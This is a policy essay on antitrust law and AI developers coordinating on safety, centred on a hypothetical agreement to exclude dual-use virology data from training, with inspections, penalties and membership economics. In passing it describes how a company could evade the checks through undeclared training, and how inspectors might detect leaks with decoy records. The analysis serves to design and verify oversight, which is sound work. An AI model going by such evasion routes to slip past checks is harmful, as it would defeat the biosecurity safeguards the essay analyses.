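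Six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying US subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the executives who publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared were agreeing to slow down, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

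The plaintiffs have to show that public praise for an essay amounted to an agreement and that subscribers got worse models as a result, which may be hard. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated will not help them. In another case this year, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's contracts with other companies had held back innovation in search. According to Legal 500, the consumers had offered no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. Worse performance could be easier to prove in a lawsuit over data exclusion, because a virologist could measure the difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

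### Whether an exemption would protect the public or the incumbents

Supporters of legal protection argue that the worst dangers spread beyond the company where they start. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) that companies free to coordinate would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Just Security, an online journal of national security law, claims that antitrust fears have limited joint work on models' ability to help with biological weapons and have stopped American companies from cooperating against Chinese rivals that copy their models through distillation. The second claim is too strong if, as Bloomberg reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing ways to detect such copying since April. But the lawsuit supports the more general worry, because subscribers took less than a week to sue over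 public statements and no assurance from a federal agency could have stopped them.

AI companies have asked for rules that newcomers would have to obey and for an antitrust exemption that would let the companies make private agreements. Current and former enforcers are mostly unconvinced. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", FTC Chair Ferguson said, meaning that established companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

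Other officials left more room for cooperation, in remarks that Mondaq collects. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law was flexible enough for safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. His department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. But he said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws on dangerous or defective products apply to AI.

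Kanter argues that companies can make safe products alone. This is right for many products but less convincing for weakest-link safeguards such as data exclusion, which achieve much less if rivals don't adopt them too.

PYMNTS reports that smaller technology companies worry about being excluded, and that lawmakers and regulators share their concern that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. The leaders could set a standard that only they can afford, or share useful research only among themselves. A joint limit on the pace of development could preserve the current ranking if it applied to everyone, but it would help smaller companies catch up if it applied only to the leaders. With data exclusion, the main danger is that large companies would keep a full model for scientists, while small developers, who often release open-weight models, would lose those customers. Small developers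 would have less reason to complain about a standard they had helped to write.

The US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether coordination between AI developers on safeguards should be left to existing law or addressed through an exemption or new guidance, and published their answers on 17 November. Most rejected a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as business review letters. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. A third supported guidance but lacked confidence in today's agencies. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without clear rules.

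The experts' preference for guidance seems right for a common list. The legal case for such a list is good enough that a clear answer from the Justice Department could reassure most companies, and a broad exemption would also cover agreements that have nothing to do with weapons. But guidance can't change the Professional Engineers decision, so companies that want a joint slowdown will need Congress to pass a law.

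### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) covers risks including theft of American models by hostile states, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially helps someone develop a CBRN or cyber weapon. According to a one-page summary from Schiff's office, price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof.

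The bill might allow companies to do more than exchange warnings. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* says they could also coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" to address the risks the bill defines, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. A list of excluded virology data would seem to qualify as a restriction aimed at biological weapons, although a plaintiff could argue that a permanent restriction is not "limited". A general slowdown would be much harder to justify under the bill unless companies could tie it to one of those risks.

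This is a reasonable compromise. It answers part of Ferguson's objection, because companies would have to tell the government what they were doing and prove that it qualified. It would also protect them from private lawsuits, which guidance cannot do. A small developer might still learn of an agreement only after the members and the Justice Department had discussed it. Publishing any agreement that affects what models can do would help.

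Supporters also tried to use the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment with similar definitions to the House Rules Committee in June. Reports from September differ on what happened next. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks and Schiff proposal had become part of the bill.

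### How European law differs

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty can prohibit behaviour that falls short of a formal agreement. Mayer Brown quotes a senior European official making this point about pricing algorithms, where an exchange of information or a "concerted practice" can be enough. Public promises to match a rival could therefore be riskier in Europe. Article 101 does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. Companies would have to show that a safer model benefits consumers, even those who want the missing data. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A list of excluded data should therefore set a minimum and leave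 every developer free to exclude more. The EU's competition chief has shown little support for reducing competition between AI companies and argues that competition reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### What remains undecided in December 2026

Congress had not finished the defence bill by mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting it to be settled together with military spending. The House version would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity law to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that without an extension, the law and its antitrust exemption expire on 11 December. If the Banks and Schiff proposal does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again. Schiff's party will then control both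 chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate technology companies. This may make it harder to exempt those companies from antitrust law.

The subscribers' lawsuit is continuing. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November that the judge had refused to let Musk's company separate its case from the others. The Justice Department's position could also change, since President Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to run the Antitrust Division. Companies that want a common list could still take up Woodward's offer of a meeting. To ask for a business review letter, they would first have to write down what they mean to exclude, who may join and what happens to a member that cheats.

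## A data-exclusion agreement, clause by clause

The hypothetical agreement below shows how the pieces described so far might fit together. Its parties are the five developers from the opening example, in which excluding dual-use data costs a company 60 and benefits each of the five by 20. The agreement covers only biology, where the evidence on filtering is best.

| Clause | What the developers agree |
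|---|---|
| Excluded data | To keep listed virology text and data out of every model the public can use. An independent board writes the list and revises it twice a year. |
| Training stages | To apply the list from the start of pretraining to the last update, including synthetic text and teacher models. |
| Vetted scientists | That a member may train a separate, fuller model and offer it to people who meet the board's criteria. |
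| Evidence | To hash training data in advance and accept 20 inspections a year between them, with one before every open-weight release. |
| Entry into force | To start on a common date once four have signed. |
| Breach | That a second team must confirm any finding. The company then loses a deposit and withdraws the model. |
| Review and exit | That the agreement ends after two years unless members renew it, and that a member gives six months' notice before leaving. |

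### The list and the board

For text, the list covers the kind of dual-use biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, such as methods for making viruses more infectious. For biological data, it covers the top three Biosecurity Data Levels. From the level below those, it covers only data on viruses that infect humans, so plant virologists are unaffected. The list applies to both existing and new data.

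The board is modeled on the Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Companies pay a fixed fee and give evidence, but competition law is a good reason to deny them a vote. Bloomfield and colleagues want regular revisions because AI and pathogen research move quickly. But a revision during a long pretraining run would put an honest company in breach, so each revision applies only to runs that start at least 90 days later.

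The board publishes its definitions but not its classifier, because someone could use the classifier to find the papers it was built to remove. Any developer that registers can get it for free.

Members could follow the list perfectly and still release dangerous models, because the list may be wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that confirming that companies obey a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. The board should therefore test filtered models, and if one gives real help with a pathogen, look for the gap in the list.

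### From pretraining to the last update

Members must filter the data at every stage of training, because a filter that starts late works much less well and a short unfiltered stage can restore what earlier filtering removed. Teacher models are harder to cover, because most companies' best existing models have probably not gone through such a broad filter. For the first year, a member may use an old model to write training text but may not train a new model to match the old one's output probabilities, because inspectors can search only the text. After that, every teacher model must have a record showing that its own training data was filtered.

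The easiest way for a developer to evade this clause is to train an undeclared copy of the model on excluded data, but that copy would still have to pass the check that the developer's public model matches the audited checkpoint.

Because a filtered model with web access can still read a virology paper, members that run closed models also have to keep monitoring them.

### Fuller models for vetted scientists

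A member may copy its filtered model and train the copy on the excluded data for scientists to use. Without this exception, the agreement would take a useful tool away from vaccine laboratories and would be harder to defend in court. The copy must stay on the member's servers, and the member can't use it to train public models. If the board lifts its restrictions on a virus because of an outbreak, scientists can use the copy at once, while public models will lack the knowledge until someone retrains them.

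Many of the controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for dangerous data would also suit a model. Users would log in with hardware keys and sign contracts that limit them to approved projects. Software would check for a sudden surge in use or a login from an unexpected country. Some American biologists may already face similar rules, since NTI reports that a November 2025 executive order requires "uniform and stringent" data-access processes for outside collaborators on federal work in AI and biology.

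Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoys, such as records of a protein that could not fold, to reveal misuse. Inspectors could adapt this idea by adding false records to the fuller model's training data and then asking the public model about them. If the public model reproduced the false details, that would show that restricted data had leaked into it, but a failure to reproduce them would prove little, because a model may have to be trained on a record many times before it can reproduce it.

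The exception is likely to fail gradually, because each member earns more by admitting more customers. After a few years, members could be accepting anyone with a company email address as a scientist. To prevent this, the board sets the admission criteria and checks a sample of each member's decisions. It also runs a shared library of restricted papers for all members' vetted users, so that a small developer without a fuller model doesn't lose all its scientific customers.

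### What the inspectors check

Before training, the company gives the inspectors a hash of its data set. The inspectors search the data on the company's machines and repeat a few segments of the training run. They also run the company's own filter on 400 documents of their choice.

Suppose the agreement requires a filter to catch 95 percent of relevant documents. With a sample of 400, the result will vary by about one percentage point by chance, so the pass mark has to be slightly below 95 percent. If it is 93 percent, a company that just meets the standard would wrongly fail about 3 percent of the time, and a filter that caught only 90 percent would wrongly pass about as often. A few hundred documents are therefore enough, provided they resemble the relevant documents in the company's actual data.

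Inspections of open-weight models have to come before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

These checks cover only declared training. The agreement depends mainly on employees being willing to report undeclared training, so members exempt reports to the inspectors from their confidentiality contracts.

### Why four signatures, and when five

With k members, each member gains 20k − 60. The last column of the table covers the case where exclusion is a weakest-link safeguard, which brings each company 100 only when all five exclude the data.

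| Members | Each member's gain | Each non-member's gain | Each member's gain in the weakest-link case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| 5 | 40 | – | 40 |

With three members, the signatories only break even, so the agreement binds nobody until four have signed, and it lapses if membership falls below four. If each of the five companies independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, there is a 92 percent chance that at least four will sign, but only a 59 percent chance that all five will.

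The four-member threshold also affects who stays. With four members, none wants to leave, because the agreement would lapse and the leaver's gain would fall from 20 to zero. With five, each is tempted to leave, because the other four would continue and the leaver would get 80 instead of 40. The agreement will therefore tend to settle at four members. Keeping a fifth requires a benefit worth more than 40 that only members get. Government contracts reserved for members might be enough, much as federal research money now rewards DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

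In the weakest-link case, four members each lose 60, so all five have to sign. The truth probably lies in between. Each company gains 100 before costs if all five join, and four members come out ahead only if each still gains more than 60 without the fifth. Whether they do depends on which company stays out. A holdout with a closed, well-monitored model would reduce the benefit only a little, but one with a leading open-weight model could remove most of it. Four signatures should therefore be enough only if they include every one of the five companies that releases open-weight models near the frontier. The drawback is that any such company can block the agreement or demand concessions for joining.

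### False alarms and penalties

Twenty inspections a year come to four for each company. If each inspection has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

Suppose that any accusation ended the agreement. A member that gains 40 a year and values next year's gain at 90 percent of this year's would value the agreement at 400 if it were sure to last. With a 64 percent chance of collapse each year, that value falls to 40/(1 − 0.9 × 0.36), or about 59. False alarms would destroy most of the agreement's value even if nobody cheated.

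For this reason, a second team examines every flagged case, using different evidence, before anyone imposes a penalty or announces a finding. If this team wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms, the yearly chance of a false accusation drops to about 5 percent and the agreement is worth about 280.

A confirmed finding is also much better evidence than a flag. Suppose one of the 20 inspections is of a company that is cheating, the inspection has a 50 percent chance of catching it, and the second team confirms 80 percent of real cases. About a third of the flagged cases would be real, compared with about nine in ten of the confirmed ones. But requiring confirmation lowers the chance of catching the company from 50 to 40 percent. These figures assume that the two teams make different mistakes. The second review doesn't help if both teams mistake the same veterinary papers for dangerous ones.

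Each member leaves a deposit with a neutral trustee to make the penalty credible. A cheater gains 40 a year more than an honest member, so with a 40 percent chance of a confirmed finding, the deposit has to exceed 40/0.4 = 100. That is two and a half times a member's yearly gain from the agreement, and companies may refuse to deposit so much or may fight every finding in court. A smaller deposit would deter only companies that also care about their reputation or the agreement's future.

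Refusing an inspection also counts as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define refusal this way, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for treating refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Review and exit

The agreement ends after two years unless members renew it, because nobody has measured what broad exclusion does to a frontier model. Members would jointly pay for an experiment to measure this in the first year and publish the results. If filtering barely reduced dangerous ability, or badly damaged legitimate science, members should let the agreement end.

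The review also has to cover members' other safeguards, since a company might relax its monitoring because its training data is filtered. Similarly, in Gan's model of the AI race, when audits make safety research more productive, companies respond to the lower risk by speeding up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

Six months' notice gives the remaining members and the government time to respond before the departing company can offer an unfiltered model. But a company is most likely to leave when it thinks it's close to winning the race, and its models may also be most dangerous then. A longer notice period would help, though it would make companies less willing to sign.

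### Companies outside and models already released

Any developer can join later on the same terms. Members don't boycott developers that stay out, since a boycott would risk a lawsuit. An open-weight developer in another country has little reason to join, so the agreement has to be useful even without that developer.

Its value depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months on an index of overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre, implies a lag of about six months. It found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, roughly matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through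 most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which could raise Epoch AI's four-month estimate to nearly eight.

None of these estimates is about biology, and AISI warns against extrapolating from cyber to other abilities, so four to eight months is only a reasonable guess for biology.

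The agreement would still be useful after those months, because it would keep the best unfiltered open-weight model about that far behind the frontier for as long as the lag lasted. But it would delay any one dangerous ability only once. Suppose that without exclusion, a member would have released an open-weight model in April 2027 that gave real help with a pathogen. An outsider's unfiltered model might offer the same help in October, just as the new American policy on DNA screening takes full effect. The six-month delay would be valuable in that case because suppliers would have had time to prepare, but it would achieve very little if defenders didn't use the time. For members' closed models, the delay would matter only where their monitoring would have failed.

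Exclusion might also slow outsiders who learn from members' models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If such copying is common, outsiders would get less virology from filtered models, though they could still train on published papers.

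Some outsiders take precautions anyway. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safety and security controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay was short and concerned cyberattacks, but a company willing to do that might also use a free filter that hardly affects general ability. Governments have put little pressure on such developers so far. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

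Members can stop distributing their own unfiltered open-weight models, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If one of those copies is good enough for an attacker's purpose, exclusion has come too late to prevent that use.

### Pausing together instead

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that companies respond to dangerous abilities when tests reveal them. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* summarises the scheme:

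1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers analyse the ability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once developers reach set safety thresholds.

Nobody publishes related research during the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

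| Version | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | Considerable, since a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Still a concern, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

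Pausing has one big advantage over exclusion. It can catch a dangerous ability from any source, including one that a model developed from harmless data. But it also requires a company to reveal that it has a dangerous model, and a false alarm is much more disruptive. With 20 tests a year and a 5 percent error rate, there would be a 64 percent chance each year of halting work at all five companies unnecessarily. Under the exclusion agreement, a false alarm only requires one company to explain itself. Felstead's main worry about the mutual auditor is that one company's failure would restrict another's output. A breach of the exclusion agreement doesn't restrict any other member's products.

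Fudenberg and Koh analyse a gentler kind of pause with two companies. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either the research or its rival catches up. The follower has no obligations and never stops, but the leader may lose its whole lead. If the two companies are level, both hold back unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case they race.

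Exclusion and pausing work best together. Exclusion can begin before anyone has built a dangerous model, and a narrow pause can deal with what exclusion misses. If a filtered model still gives real help with a pathogen, its developer should withhold it while the board looks for the gap in the list.

### Making exclusion a legal duty

A law could replace the weakest clauses. It would bind all five developers and any newcomers, so no company could earn 80 by staying out. Fines could exceed any deposit companies would agree to. Felstead notes that companies don't violate antitrust law by pausing when a law requires it, and the same reasoning should cover data exclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues also favour legal controls on new pathogen data, since they think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for such risks.

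Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already provides a partial basis for such an agreement. It sets requirements for evaluation, risk mitigation and reporting for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Felstead describes such provisions as a coordinated way to raise the minimum standard of safety. A developer could exclude data to reduce risk under Article 55, but the article doesn't require it, so European authorities would still have to write the list of excluded data and the duty to exclude it.

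A US state could ban companies from offering its residents a general-purpose model trained on listed data. One large state's ban might affect the models sold across the country, because a company would rather not pretrain a second frontier model for the other states. The effect would be weaker if companies could cheaply train a copy of the filtered model on the listed data and sell that copy elsewhere. Congress could also override the state's law.

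A legal duty would leave two problems unsolved. Undeclared training would be as hard to detect as before, although investigators could demand documents and question employees under oath. And neither the EU nor a state government could stop people from downloading a model released abroad.

A two-year voluntary agreement is still worth trying first, because a legislature that acted now would have to choose which viruses and laboratory methods to list without any evidence from frontier models. If the trial went well, a law should follow, because the agreement gives its fifth member an ongoing reason to leave. The law should set the duty and the fines but let the board update the list, since a list written into the statute would soon be out of date.
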